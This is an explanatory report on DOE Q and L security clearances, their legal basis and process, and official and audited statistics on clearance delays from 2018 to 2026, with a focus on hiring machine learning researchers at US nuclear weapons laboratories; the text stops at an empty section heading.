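# Security clearance delays and the hiring of machine learning researchers at US nuclear weapons laboratories

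## What a Q or L clearance is and how one is granted

The United States designs and maintains its nuclear weapons at three laboratories: Los Alamos and Sandia in New Mexico, and Lawrence Livermore in California. Contractors run them for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy (DOE) responsible for the stockpile. Much of the work involves classified information, which staff may see only with a security clearance, an official finding that a person is eligible to receive it. DOE grants its own clearances, Q and L, alongside the Top Secret and Secret clearances used in the rest of the government. A new employee usually waits months for one. The wait may affect which machine learning researchers the laboratories can hire, because these researchers have other employers to choose from.

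### Restricted Data

Most classified information in the United States is classified because an official decided, under an executive order, that its release would damage national security. Nuclear weapons information has a separate legal basis, the Atomic Energy Act. Congress created a category for it, Restricted Data, in the 1946 Act and kept the category when it rewrote the Act in 1954, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*.

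The Department of Energy (DOE)'s *Restricted Data*, a glossary entry that follows the Act, defines the term as all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Information leaves the category only when the government declassifies it or formally moves it out. DOE's *Formerly Restricted Data* describes one way to move it out, in which DOE and the Defense Department jointly remove data that relates mainly to the military use of weapons. This data, called Formerly Restricted Data, is still classified, but people with ordinary Top Secret or Secret clearances can see it.

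DOE has separate clearances because of section 145 of the Act, printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*. Contractors must agree in writing not to give anyone access to Restricted Data until the government has investigated that person's "character, associations, and loyalty" and the Atomic Energy Commission has determined that access would not endanger the common defense and security. DOE has since inherited the Commission's role, so it makes this decision even for someone who already holds a Top Secret clearance from another agency, such as the State Department. DOE may, however, accept another agency's investigation if that agency granted a clearance based on it. The U.S. Code's *Access to Restricted Data* also lets Defense Department staff, contractors and troops receive the Restricted Data their duties require after a check under that department's own procedures.

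### Q and L beside Top Secret and Secret

The Department of Energy (DOE)'s *Personnel Security* (2022), internal order 472.2A, sets the rules for both clearances. The order calls Q and L "access authorizations", but DOE staff and the laboratories call them clearances. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, puts the Q investigation in the same tier as Top Secret's and the L investigation in the same tier as Secret's.

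| Clearance | Investigation | Restricted Data | Special nuclear material | Other classified information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | Same tier as Top Secret | All levels | Category I (the most sensitive holdings) and below | Up to Top Secret |
| Top Secret | High tier | None by itself | None | Up to Top Secret |
| L | Same tier as Secret | Confidential only | Normally Categories II and III | Up to Secret |
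| Secret | Moderate tier | None by itself | None | Up to Secret |

Someone with an L clearance can read a Secret document about a foreign army but needs a Q clearance to read a Secret document about warhead design. Warhead design is Restricted Data, and an L clearance gives access to Restricted Data only at its lowest level, Confidential.

Even a Q clearance does not give access to all classified information. Whoever holds the information must also decide that the person needs it for an official task, a finding DOE calls need-to-know. The person needs further approvals for intelligence sources, cryptographic information, special access programmes, and the nuclear weapon data that NNSA sorts into categories called Sigmas.

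The current version of the order is 472.2A with Change 1, which DOE approved on 10 June 2022 and amended on 28 October 2024. In August 2026, the Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026) combined eight other security orders into one. It left 472.2A in force and refers readers to it for personnel security. Fermilab, a DOE physics laboratory in Illinois, kept 472.2A Change 1 in its contract when it updated the list of applicable orders on 18 August 2026. An older version can still apply to a laboratory, because a contractor's obligations under a cancelled order last until the government amends the contract.

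Some details on NNSA's public web page, the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Security*, are out of date. The page cites the previous order, names a defunct bureau as the investigator, and allows 60 days between the drug test and signing the application, while the current order allows 90. Its outline of the process still matches the current order.

### Who hires and who clears

Most people at the weapons laboratories work for the contractor, not the government. The contractor recruits them, pays them and assigns their work, but it cannot grant them clearances. Under Order 472.2A, only trained federal employees of DOE may make the final decision to grant a clearance. Contractor staff who support the personnel security offices may not make that decision.

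The Department of Energy also allows a laboratory contractor to request a clearance only after finding it essential to a person's tasks under the contract. The contractor may not request clearances to build a pool of cleared employees, to prepare for unspecified classified work, or to test whether someone is fit to hire. So a laboratory that expects to need more machine learning staff in two years cannot start clearing candidates now. It also may not treat a person's clearance status as a determining factor in hiring, which on its face rules out choosing the weaker of two candidates because that person already holds a Q clearance.

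### One applicant's path

Suppose Livermore wants to hire a machine learning researcher, a US citizen who has never held a clearance, for a project that uses weapons design data.

After making an offer, the laboratory sponsors the researcher for a clearance. It conducts its own background review, arranges a drug test and checks proof of citizenship, normally a passport or birth certificate. It then sends DOE a request with a written justification, which must describe the job's duties and the kinds of classified information involved. DOE does not accept a general statement that the contract requires a clearance. The laboratory's recruiters and security staff largely control how long these steps take.

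The researcher, meanwhile, completes Standard Form 86, the government's questionnaire for national security positions. It asks about past addresses, jobs, education, arrests, foreign associations, finances, and drug and alcohol use. The speed of this step depends mostly on the applicant, and someone who has moved often or lived abroad has more to look up. Designated laboratory employees check the form for gaps before it goes to DOE. DOE returns deficient requests for correction, which adds another round of review.

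The government calls the application phase "initiation." It ends when a DOE personnel security office has reviewed the papers and a federal employee has released them to the investigators. For the weapons laboratories, that office is NNSA's Office of Personnel and Facility Clearances and Classification.

The next step is the investigation, over which neither the laboratory nor NNSA has much control. It is usually done by the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Defense Department, which GAO says carries out about 95 percent of all federal background investigations. The FBI handles a few groups, including people in special access programmes. Investigators check employment, criminal and credit records and, depending on the clearance level and what they find, interview the applicant, neighbours, co-workers and references. The laboratory can help by making the applicant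 and colleagues available, but it cannot shorten the queue at DCSA. The Department of Energy lists the investigating agency's workload, foreign residence, foreign employment and past trouble with the law among the factors that determine how long a case takes.

DCSA sends its report back to the NNSA office, which decides whether to grant the clearance, a step called adjudication. Under the order, officials must grant the clearance if they have no information in any area of concern. If they do have such information, they must resolve it first. They may write to the applicant with questions and a deadline, order a credit report, consult counterintelligence staff, hold a recorded interview, or arrange a mental health evaluation. An interview also needs approval from a chief security officer. Each of these steps adds time, and the delay again depends partly on how quickly the applicant answers.

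If doubts remain, the case moves to Administrative Review, whose rules the Department of Energy (2024) updated in July 2024. The applicant receives a written summary of the concerns and can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, where the applicant must show why DOE should grant the clearance. Either side can appeal.

After a favourable decision, the researcher attends a security briefing given by the laboratory and signs a nondisclosure agreement, Standard Form 312. The laboratory also controls the remaining steps, which are confirming need-to-know and opening the relevant files and computer systems.

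People who already hold an active clearance from another federal agency can skip most of this process through reciprocity, DOE's acceptance of another agency's investigation or decision. DOE gives its offices five working days to make a reciprocity decision, not counting the time spent obtaining the old investigative file. A temporary clearance from another agency does not automatically carry over.

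### Citizenship and the grounds for concern

Only US citizens aged 18 or over can receive a clearance, so permanent residents are ineligible. The Department of Energy (DOE) can give a non-citizen with urgently needed expertise a Limited Access Authorization, but this excludes both Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data, so it does not help with nuclear weapons work. Naturalized citizens are eligible on the same terms as people born in the country. Dual citizens are also eligible, and DOE does not regard dual citizenship alone as a counterintelligence indicator.

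For everything else, DOE adjudicators apply the National Security Adjudicative Guidelines, which the Director of National Intelligence issued for the whole government in 2017. The guidelines cover thirteen areas of concern and list, for each, facts that count against an applicant and facts that can outweigh them. Three of these areas come up repeatedly in DOE's own instructions.

The first is foreign ties. Applicants and clearance holders must report foreign bank accounts, property and business interests, and any continuing personal relationship with a foreign national that involves affection, obligation or intimacy. They must also report a close relative's move to a country that DOE considers sensitive. They need not report casual contact. Reporting a tie does not disqualify anyone, but the adjudicator assesses it and may ask a counterintelligence office for help.

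A statute known as the Bond Amendment forbids agencies to clear an addict or anyone who currently uses a controlled substance unlawfully. DOE does not set a number of days after which use stops being current. Instead, it considers whether the use was recent enough to show that the person is still actively engaged in it. NNSA follows federal law, so marijuana use counts as unlawful even in states that have legalised it. For Q and L clearances, but not ordinary Top Secret and Secret clearances, the amendment also disqualifies people who have served a year or more in prison for a crime, were dishonourably discharged from the military, or have been found mentally incompetent by an adjudicating authority. DOE can waive these three disqualifications.

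Money problems alone rarely lead to a denial. According to NNSA, bankruptcy is a legitimate way to deal with debt and does not prevent an application, but most bankruptcy cases require extra inquiry, as do unfiled tax returns. Applicants must also report debts more than 120 days overdue, wage garnishments, and unusual gains of $10,000 or more, such as an inheritance. A researcher with a messy but innocent financial history may well get the clearance after a longer wait.

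### Four dates

Accounts of clearance delays often run together four events that can fall months apart.

The applicant's own wait begins on the day of accepting the offer. DOE's part begins only later, when the laboratory's request reaches it.

The contractor decides when a new hire starts work. Order 472.2A governs access to classified information and lets the contractor give uncleared employees duties that need no clearance. It also lets the laboratory keep and reassign someone whose clearance DOE has denied. How often the laboratories let new hires start before they are cleared, and on what work, depends on local practice.

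Entry rules for restricted buildings vary by site. Under the Department of Energy's 2026 order, each contractor designs its own badge programme, which a federal official approves as part of the site's security plan. An uncleared person may be able to enter some areas with an escort. A job with no classified content can still require a background investigation because of its location. The U.S. Code's *Background investigations of certain personnel at Department of Energy facilities* (2025) requires the Secretary of Energy to ensure an investigation to the section 145 standard for every laboratory employee who works in or around a place where Restricted Data is present, or who may have regular access to such a place. Federal site managers can also require a full clearance where they see no other reasonable way to prevent accidental exposure to classified information.

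A person normally gets access to classified information only after the clearance decision, a security briefing, a signed agreement and a finding of need-to-know. In exceptional cases, DOE grants interim access during the investigation.

The most complete government statistics on clearance speed count the days from the start of initiation to the adjudicator's decision. Neither of those points is one of the four dates, so a researcher's wait between accepting an offer and opening a first classified file can be considerably longer than the official figure for the same case.

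## Official timing records: how long DOE clearances took, 2018 to 2026

In the last three months of 2025, the average Q clearance for a DOE contractor employee took about 141 days from the start of initiation to the decision, and the average L clearance took about 93 days. Both averages leave out the slowest tenth of cases. The Q wait has varied widely, from 385 days in early fiscal 2018 to 105 in early 2022 and 184 in early 2025. The L wait has varied much less since 2024.

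The investigation, which DCSA usually carries out, takes up about three-quarters of the wait for a Q clearance. So the wait for a machine learning researcher at Los Alamos depends heavily on how many people elsewhere in the government are also waiting for investigations.

### The DOE series

The figures come from slides that DOE presents to the National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC), where federal agencies and their contractors discuss the rules for classified work. DCSA supplies the figures, which cover all DOE contractors and don't list the weapons laboratories separately, so clearances could take longer than the average at a laboratory whose applicants have more foreign ties than usual. The slides label the investigations for Q and L clearances as Top Secret and Secret, respectively.

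Federal fiscal years start on 1 October, so the first quarter of fiscal 2026 ran from October to December 2025. Each time is the average for the fastest 90 percent of cases DOE decided in that period. These averages are the best public record of DOE's waits, although GAO has noted that reviewers have found inaccurate and inconsistent timing data at several agencies.

| Period | Q: average days | L: average days | Q-level decisions | L-level decisions |
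|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early fiscal 2018 | 385 | 177 | – | – |
| January–March 2022 | 105 | – | – | – |
| January–March 2023 | 109 | – | – | – |
| Fiscal 2024 (range) | 144 to 174 | 82 to 98 | – | – |
| October–December 2024 | 179 | 101 | 1,874 | 567 |
| January–March 2025 | 184 | 96 | 1,860 | 587 |
| April–June 2025 | under 200 | about 110 or less | 2,262 | 614 |
| July–September 2025 | under 200 | about 110 or less | 2,402 | 482 |
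| October–December 2025 | about 141 | about 93 | 2,741 | 410 |

The rows for October 2024 to March 2025 come from NISPPAC's *Public Meeting Report for the 74th Meeting* (2025). NISPPAC (2026) published the later decision counts with the minutes of its March 2026 meeting. For April to September 2025, the table gives only an upper limit, taken from the scale of the monthly charts in the slides. The totals in the last row are approximate because they are sums of rounded averages for each phase. A DOE official read out those averages at the March meeting, and NISPPAC (2026) released a transcript. The official was unclear about which quarter the averages described, but the accompanying decision counts match October to December 2025.

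While the wait fell, DOE's Q-level decisions rose 47 percent, from 1,860 in the first quarter of 2025 to 2,741 in the last, so the improvement did not come from a drop in DOE's own workload. L-level decisions fell 30 percent over the same period. In all of 2025, DOE decided 9,265 initial Q cases and 2,093 initial L cases, so the Q figure describes most new DOE contractor employees who need a clearance.

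### Where the days go

In early 2025 a Q clearance took 184 days: 24 for initiation, 139 for investigation and 21 for adjudication. By the end of the year the total had fallen by 43 days, with initiation taking about 4 days, investigation 108 and adjudication 29. Investigation shortened the most, by 31 days, while adjudication took 8 days longer.

The speedup in DOE's cases in 2025 was almost entirely in Q clearances, and L clearance times hardly changed. An L clearance took 96 days in early 2025, with 9 for initiation, 73 for investigation and 14 for adjudication. At the end of the year it took about 93 days, with about 6, 71 and 16 for the same phases.

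The fall in initiation time should be interpreted cautiously. At the March 2026 meeting, a DOE official confirmed in response to a listener's question that DOE starts counting once the applicant's electronic form has gone through the government's system. The four days therefore exclude the time an applicant spends filling in Standard Form 86. The official definition of end-to-end time starts earlier, when the agency begins to collect information from the applicant. If DOE's practice or data entry changed during 2025, DOE may have stopped counting some of the 20 days without anyone getting a clearance sooner.

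The fall in investigation time is easier to believe because DCSA's government-wide results show it too. DCSA's Top Secret-level investigations averaged 108 days from October to December 2025, the same as DOE's. The average for DOE's Q investigations fell from about 114 days in November to 96 in December.

DOE's Top Secret-level investigations averaged 130 and 139 days in the two quarters before the May 2025 meeting, when the government's target was 80 days. The minutes of that meeting nevertheless record that DOE met or exceeded its investigation and adjudication goals in those quarters.

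### How a queue lengthens the wait

An investigation can take 139 days without an investigator working on it for anything like that long. For much of the time the file is waiting for an investigator to become free, or for another agency to answer a request for records. Queueing theory has a simple rule for such waits, Little's law, which holds when a queue is fairly steady:

average wait = cases pending ÷ cases finished per day

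In spring 2025, DOE's adjudicators had 631 initial Q cases pending. They had decided 1,860 in the first 90 days of the year, or about 21 a day, which implies a wait of about 30 days. The reported average was 21 days, but it should be lower than this estimate because it leaves out the slowest tenth of cases.

A small daily shortfall in finished cases can add weeks to the wait for a clearance. If an agency receives 1,000 cases a day and finishes 950, after a year it has about 18,000 more cases in the queue, and each new applicant waits about 19 days longer, even though the investigators are working at the same speed. Finishing as many cases as it receives would only stop the wait from growing. To bring the wait back down, the agency has to finish more cases than it receives until the extra cases are gone.

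The published averages also lag behind the queue, because they include only finished cases. The case of someone who applied at the worst point of a backlog enters the averages months later, perhaps when the queue is already shrinking, as happened in 2025.

### The backlog of 2018 and the relapse of 2024

The 385-day wait dates from the worst backlog in the series, which peaked in April 2018, when the government had 725,000 investigations pending. The bureau that DCSA later replaced handled them at the time.

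The government responded that year with a reform programme called Trusted Workforce 2.0, run by the interagency Security, Suitability, and Credentialing Performance Accountability Council. According to the council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Transition Report* (2025), the first phase lasted until 2021 and concentrated on reducing the backlog. It included moving the investigation bureau into the Defense Department. The second phase, from 2020 to 2024, replaced periodic reinvestigations with continuous vetting. Agencies used to reinvestigate clearance holders every five to ten years, which took up investigators who were also needed for new applicants. Under continuous vetting, automated checks of criminal, financial and other records run all the time, and an investigator steps in only when a check turns something up.

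By early 2022 the wait for a Q clearance had fallen to 105 days, and a year later it was 109. It then rose to between 144 and 174 days during fiscal 2024 and reached 184 in early 2025, an increase of 75 percent in three years. GAO found that average times for initial Top Secret clearances across the government also rose steadily from fiscal 2022 to fiscal 2025.

Several problems contributed to the delays. *How Long Does It Take to Get a Security Clearance* (2024), from ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, reported repeated computer outages, a caseload that had grown by about 13,000 in a year, and a larger share of complex cases. A fault in the defense adjudicators' case system also delayed some decisions, though unaffected cases still took only 20 days to adjudicate. DOE, which adjudicates its own cases, shows no sign of that problem, since its Q adjudications averaged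 20 days in late 2024. At the May 2025 meeting, DCSA also attributed delays to slow name checks, in which the FBI searches its files for each applicant.

A long-running software project, the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS), was behind the outages. NBIS is supposed to handle a case from application to continuous vetting, and many of the remaining reforms depend on it. GAO found that the project still lacked a reliable schedule, which put its goal of finishing development in fiscal 2027 at risk. *DCSA's Identity Crisis, Congressional Scrutiny, and GAO's Stark Warnings* (ClearanceJobs, 2026) describes a congressional hearing at which participants acknowledged past shortcomings and agreed on the need to make NBIS work.

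### The recovery of 2025 and 2026

DCSA's pending cases fell from more than 290,000 in September 2024 to 222,000 in May 2025 and about 98,000 in January 2026. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives quarterly counts alongside the average end-to-end time for the fastest 90 percent of Top Secret-level cases across the government. Its counts are somewhat lower than DCSA's for the same dates, and published backlog counts often differ by tens of thousands.

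| Quarter | DCSA cases pending | Government-wide wait, Top Secret level (days) |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 259,000 | 183 |
| October–December 2024 | 244,000 | 199 |
| January–March 2025 | 215,000 | 206 |
| April–June 2025 | 203,000 | 201 |
| July–September 2025 | 162,000 | 220 |
| October–December 2025 | 109,000 | 205 |
| January–March 2026 | 101,000 | 148 |
| April–June 2026 | 121,000 | 146 (projected) |

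The table shows this lag. The queue shrank by more than a third between the summers of 2024 and 2025, but the reported wait rose because DCSA was finishing old cases. The average did not drop sharply until early 2026. DOE recovered sooner than the government as a whole. Its Q wait was about 20 days below the government-wide average in the two quarters around the start of 2025 and 64 days below it by the end of that year.

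DCSA's Top Secret investigations alone averaged 157 days in July to September 2025, then 108, 90 and 67 days in the next three quarters, the last being April to June 2026. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) gives 60 days for that last quarter instead of 67. By either figure, the average fell by more than half in nine months. The Secret-level average fell less, from 68 days to 49 in the main report.

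In March 2026, DCSA told NISPPAC that it credited the improvement to working with the FBI to clear the backlog of name checks, adopting some of the newer, less time-consuming investigative standards, and using expedited reviews more widely. It had also used overtime while cutting its own staff. Lower demand may also have helped, because the federal workforce was shrinking in 2025. The effect of lower demand is hard to separate from that of the reforms.

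The end of routine reinvestigations probably explains little of the 2025 drop in the queue. The government scheduled 7,716 of them in January to March 2025 and 337 in the last quarter, but the queue fell by about 106,000 cases between those quarters. Most of the benefit of ending them had come earlier, as continuous vetting replaced them. At DOE, decisions on Top Secret-level reinvestigations fell from 307 to 44 a quarter during 2025. DOE now opens a reinvestigation only when it cannot resolve an alert or something the employee has reported, so the few that remain are difficult and slow.

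Other reforms have barely started to affect new applicants:

- A simpler questionnaire is due to replace Standard Form 86 and two similar forms, but the government collected only about 300 of the new ones in April to June 2026.
- The FBI became the first agency approved to investigate under the full new standards in April 2026. The others have until the end of fiscal 2027.
- An automated service now decides less complex cases for 39 agencies, out of a target of 68, and can save weeks of adjudication.
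- DCSA is trying to reduce the number of incomplete applications it sends back, which was 2.9 percent in the spring of 2026. Each one costs an average of 12.5 days.

DCSA has made larger claims for artificial intelligence. In June 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described the agency's use of AI to make many small decisions that it then passes up to a person. The average Top Secret-level investigation in that quarter still took 67 days, or 82 with the slowest cases included, so "months to hours" may be true of particular checks but not of a typical applicant's wait.

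### The shutdown

The federal government shut down for lack of funding from 1 October to 12 November 2025, in the middle of this recovery. The Performance Accountability Council's *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR (Legacy Metrics)* (2026) links the shutdown to only one effect, fewer preliminary determinations, which are the early decisions that let people begin work. DCSA still reduced its queue to about 117,000 cases by the end of 2025, 56 percent lower than in January, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR* (2026).

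DOE's monthly counts suggest a short disruption. DOE decided 862 initial Q cases in September 2025, 739 in October, 679 in November and 1,323 in December, by far the most in any month of the year. This pattern would be expected if the shutdown had delayed decisions, or their entry in the database, and staff had then caught up. The slides give no reason for the increase, and a burst of finished investigations from DCSA would also have raised the December count. Nearly half of the quarter's decisions came in December, so that unusual month strongly affects the 141-day average.

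### Since the start of 2026

DOE's figures for late 2025 are almost a year old, and DCSA has become faster since. If DOE's investigations kept pace with DCSA's average, as they did at the end of 2025, and the other two phases stayed the same, a Q clearance in April to June 2026 would have taken about 100 days: 4 for initiation, 67 for investigation and 29 for adjudication. Including the slowest tenth of investigations would raise the total to about 115 days, and including the slowest adjudications would raise it somewhat further. These rough estimates would be too low if DOE's adjudicators have struggled to keep up with the faster flow of cases.

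The queue has also begun to grow again, from a low of 98,000 in January 2026 to 121,000 in April to June according to the Council's main report, or to more than 152,000 according to its supplement. Part of the increase comes from the reforms, because continuous vetting produces alerts and some alerts need an investigator. These cases tripled in one quarter, from 9,000 to 27,000. The military and other agencies also submitted more new requests, partly for seasonal hiring. The Council warned that the longer queue could slow investigations in the following quarters.

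If DCSA kept finishing cases at the same rate, a rise from 98,000 to 121,000 cases in the queue would lengthen the average wait by almost a quarter. The alert cases may need less work than a full investigation, so the real effect could be smaller. DCSA aims in its 2026 plan to make the faster pace permanent. The government's end-to-end target for Top Secret-level cases is 75 days, about half the average in early 2026.

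### DOE and defense contractors

Defense contractors are a useful comparison because the same agency investigates their employees, and because they compete with the weapons laboratories for machine learning researchers who want to do classified work. The fairest comparison is for October to December 2025, when the DOE and defense contractor figures both covered the fastest 90 percent of cases. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) confirms this coverage for the defense figures.

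| October–December 2025 | Initiation | Investigation | Adjudication | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOE contractors, Q | 4 | 108 | 29 | 141 |
| Defense contractors, Top Secret | 19 | 140 | 68 | 227 |
| DOE contractors, L | 6 | 71 | 16 | 93 |
| Defense contractors, Secret | 19 | 71 | 66 | 156 |

A Q clearance took 86 days less than a defense contractor's Top Secret clearance. The gap was about 60 days a year earlier, when defense contractors averaged 239 days and DOE averaged 179. For the lower clearances, the gap was 63 days. Investigations took 71 days for both groups, but defense contractors waited 50 days longer for adjudication and 13 days longer for initiation. For Q and Top Secret clearances, adjudication accounted for 39 of the 86 days and investigation for 32. It is unclear why DCSA finished DOE's investigations sooner at this level. The two groups may differ in how complicated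 their applicants' backgrounds are, or in how old the cases were when DCSA finished them.

The gap in adjudication has a clearer cause. DOE's own officials decide its cases, while DCSA decides those of defense contractors. As DCSA worked through its investigation backlog, finished files reached its adjudicators faster than they could decide them. Between the end of September 2025 and 21 February 2026, the number of defense contractor cases in investigation fell from about 24,000 to 13,500, while the number awaiting adjudication doubled from about 6,000 to 12,000. Incident reports and cases from continuous vetting added to the adjudicators' load. Because part of the backlog had moved from investigation to adjudication, the improvement an applicant noticed would have been smaller than the investigation figures alone indicate.

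DCSA expected adjudication to speed up markedly in the next quarter, but the figures it presented to NISPPAC in September 2026 showed little sign of this. ClearanceJobs reported that an initial Top Secret clearance for a defense contractor employee averaged 243 days: 20 for initiation, 97 for investigation and 126 for adjudication. A Secret clearance averaged 197 days, including 117 for adjudication. Adjudication took longer than investigation for both clearances.

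These numbers are not comparable with the earlier ones, because DCSA had switched to averaging all cases. They are also not directly comparable with DOE's 141 days, which covers an earlier period and leaves out the slowest tenth of cases. The effect of including every case is known only for investigations, where it raised the government-wide Top Secret-level average from 67 to 82 days in April to June 2026. A similar effect would explain only a small part of the rise in average defense adjudication time from 68 to 126 days. But the slowest adjudications often involve serious unresolved concerns, and a few very long cases could raise that average much more.

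DOE's adjudicators have so far avoided a backlog this large. Their average time to adjudicate a Q case rose from 21 days to 29 during 2025, while they handled nearly 50% more cases.

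## Audits of the timing records: what the official figures miss

In December 2025 GAO reported that most of the government clearance statistics it had checked were wrong or missing. From fiscal 2020 to fiscal 2024, DCSA had understated the average time for each phase of a clearance at agencies including DOE. DOE's waits before October 2024 were therefore probably longer than its charts showed, although the error cannot explain most of the rise after 2022. Even correctly calculated averages left out the slowest tenth of cases and the days applicants spent on their forms.

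### What GAO checked

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the clearance process and has collected quarterly statistics from more than 100 agencies since 2019. GAO chose seven of these agencies, including DOE and DCSA, and examined 305 of their statistics for April to June 2024. For most of the statistics, the auditors recalculated the figure from the agency's records of individual cases and compared the result with the figure ODNI was using. They found that 118 statistics were inaccurate and 73 were missing, together 63 percent of the total. More than half of the inaccurate ones were off by at least 50 percent.

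This method detects errors in calculation. If an agency had entered the wrong date for a case, however, GAO's figure would still have matched the official one, so the real number of errors could be higher. The seven agencies were not a random sample, so the 63 percent figure cannot be generalized to the rest of the government.

The timeliness figures were less accurate than the rest, with 36 of 42 inaccurate. GAO traced 30 of the 36 to a single DCSA error that affected the recorded timing of 95 percent of clearances completed across the government. ODNI calculated the other 12 timeliness figures, and six of them were inaccurate, though each by less than 20 percent.

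GAO picked DOE partly because ODNI considered the department a consistent reporter, and it found only one gap in DOE's data. But DOE had reported deciding 28 Secret-level reinvestigations of federal employees, while its case records showed 53. GAO could not tell which number was right, so it divided the difference by the average of the two and put the inaccuracy at 62 percent. DOE had also given ODNI two different answers to the same question about how many people held clearances. These mistakes don't affect the waiting times of new contractor employees, but they are a reason to treat DOE's case counts as approximate.

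GAO does not list DOE's six timeliness figures, but its totals imply that all six were wrong. DCSA's error affected 30 figures, 12 for the Defense Department and six each for DOE, the Treasury and the General Services Administration, and GAO found all 30 inaccurate. The size of the errors in DOE's figures is not public.

### How the error worked

ODNI's rule for the fastest 90 percent is to rank cases by end-to-end time, remove the slowest tenth, and use the remaining cases for every average. DCSA did this for the end-to-end average, but for each phase it ranked the cases again by time spent in that phase and removed the slowest tenth of that list. Its four averages therefore described four different sets of cases.

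Suppose an agency finishes ten cases. For simplicity, this example leaves out initiation. Eight cases take 100 days to investigate and 20 to adjudicate. One takes 300 days to investigate and 20 to adjudicate, and one takes 100 days to investigate and 200 to adjudicate.

| Method | Investigation (days) | Adjudication (days) | Sum (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the slowest whole case (ODNI's rule) | 100 | 40 | 140 |
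| Remove the slowest case in each phase (DCSA's error) | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| Count all ten cases | 120 | 38 | 158 |

ODNI's rule excludes the case with the slow investigation because it took longest overall, at 320 days. The case with the slow adjudication stays in, so the average adjudication is (8 × 20 + 200) ÷ 9, or 40 days. DCSA's method also excludes the 200-day adjudication, and the average falls to 20 days. The rule allows the agency to ignore one slow case in ten, but DCSA's method ignores two, each in the phase where it was slow.

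DCSA removed the slowest tenth of cases from each phase separately, which lowers a phase's average at least as much as removing any other tenth. Its averages could therefore match the correct ones but never exceed them. The gap is widest when different people are delayed in different phases. At the General Services Administration, the reported adjudication time was 8 days, but the correct figure was 14. Of the 30 affected figures, 14 were off by 20 percent or more. In one case, ODNI credited the Defense Department with meeting a goal for contractor staff that it had missed.

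DCSA's end-to-end average followed the rule, so a published total is too low only if someone got it by adding up the phases.

The error lasted five years, partly because ODNI left it to the agencies to ensure their data were accurate. ODNI staff looked for anomalies and odd trends, but officials at most of the seven agencies told GAO that ODNI had never given them feedback on their data. When GAO recommended a proper process for testing the data, ODNI replied that it lacked the infrastructure and expertise to conduct audits. DCSA accepted GAO's account of the error and said it had corrected the method starting with the first quarter of fiscal 2025 (October to December 2024).

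### Whether the error reached DOE's charts

The error in the figures DCSA sent to ODNI probably also affected DOE's charts. DOE's slides in NISPPAC (2024), from a meeting held six weeks after fiscal 2024 ended, list DCSA as the source of the metrics and label them as the fastest 90 percent. The chart DOE showed NISPPAC in May 2025 stacks the averages for the three phases, so the height of each bar is their sum, which is the kind of total the error made too low. If DOE built its earlier charts the same way, they understated its waits from fiscal 2020 to 2024. This is an inference, because GAO examined the ODNI figures, not DOE's slides, and DCSA could have calculated the two separately.

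The correction might also have created part of the apparent rise into fiscal 2025. DOE's highest quarterly average for a Q clearance in fiscal 2024 was 174 days, and the first average after the correction was 179. If the earlier figure was 3 percent too low, the average did not rise between those two quarters.

Most of the rise over the longer period looks real. The Q wait went from 109 days in early 2023 to at least 144 in fiscal 2024, and DCSA used the same faulty method throughout, so the correction did not contribute to that increase. The size of the full rise from early 2022 to early 2025 depends on how wrong the first figure was. If the 105 days reported for early 2022 were 20 percent too low, the true wait was about 131 days, and the increase to 184 was 40 percent instead of 75.

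The growing backlog also suggests a real slowdown. Federal News Network's *DCSA ‘tiger team’ digs into growing background investigations backlog* reports that the backlog had been rising since 2023 and was the largest in five years by the end of fiscal 2024.

The average Top Secret wait for defense contractors did not jump when the method changed. ClearanceJobs put it at 249 days in the last quarter under the old method, and the average for the next quarter was 239. Either the correction was small, a real improvement offset it, or the defense total was DCSA's end-to-end average, which was already correct.

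DOE reported 385 days for early fiscal 2018, before the error began, and 105 days for 2022, after it began, so the recovery from the 2018 backlog was probably somewhat smaller than it appears. The fall from 184 to 141 days during 2025 should be unaffected, because both figures come from after the correction.

### Time left out of the count

Even without DCSA's error, the official count started late. ODNI counted initiation from the day the applicant submitted the form to the day the agency sent it to the investigators. According to officials at five of the seven agencies GAO reviewed, people typically take 3 to 10 days to fill in the form and, if the agency finds a mistake, another 2 to 5 days to correct and resubmit it. The count could therefore miss as many as 15 days. Only some applications need correcting. DCSA finds errors in 5 percent, while the U.S. Agency for International Development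 said it found them in half.

ODNI planned to introduce a new definition in fiscal 2026 that includes the time an applicant spends on the electronic form. DOE's March 2026 description of its count still fits the old definition, because its clock starts only once the form has gone through. Counting from the day the applicant starts the form would raise the 141 days for a Q clearance in late 2025 to about 144 to 151, or up to 156 if the form has to be sent back.

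The interval between accepting an offer and starting the form is harder to estimate, and there seem to be no public figures for it. Some of the laboratory's own checks and paperwork happen during this interval, and DOE's 90-day limit between drug test and signature allows it to be long. A laboratory could calculate the average from its own hiring records.

The largest omission is the slowest tenth of cases, though their average investigation time can be calculated. In April to June 2026, DCSA's Top Secret-level investigations averaged 67 days for the fastest 90 percent and 82 days for all cases. For every 100 investigations, that is 8,200 days in total, of which the fastest 90 took 6,030. The other ten took the remaining 2,170 days, or about 217 days each. The same calculation gives about 129 days for the slowest tenth at the Secret level.

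One in ten Top Secret-level applicants waited about seven months for the investigation alone, more than three times as long as the rest. Neither DOE nor DCSA publishes a breakdown of who is in this slower group. DOE lists foreign residence and foreign employment among the factors that lengthen a case, so a machine learning researcher who studied or worked abroad is more likely than most applicants to be in it.

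### The change to counting every case

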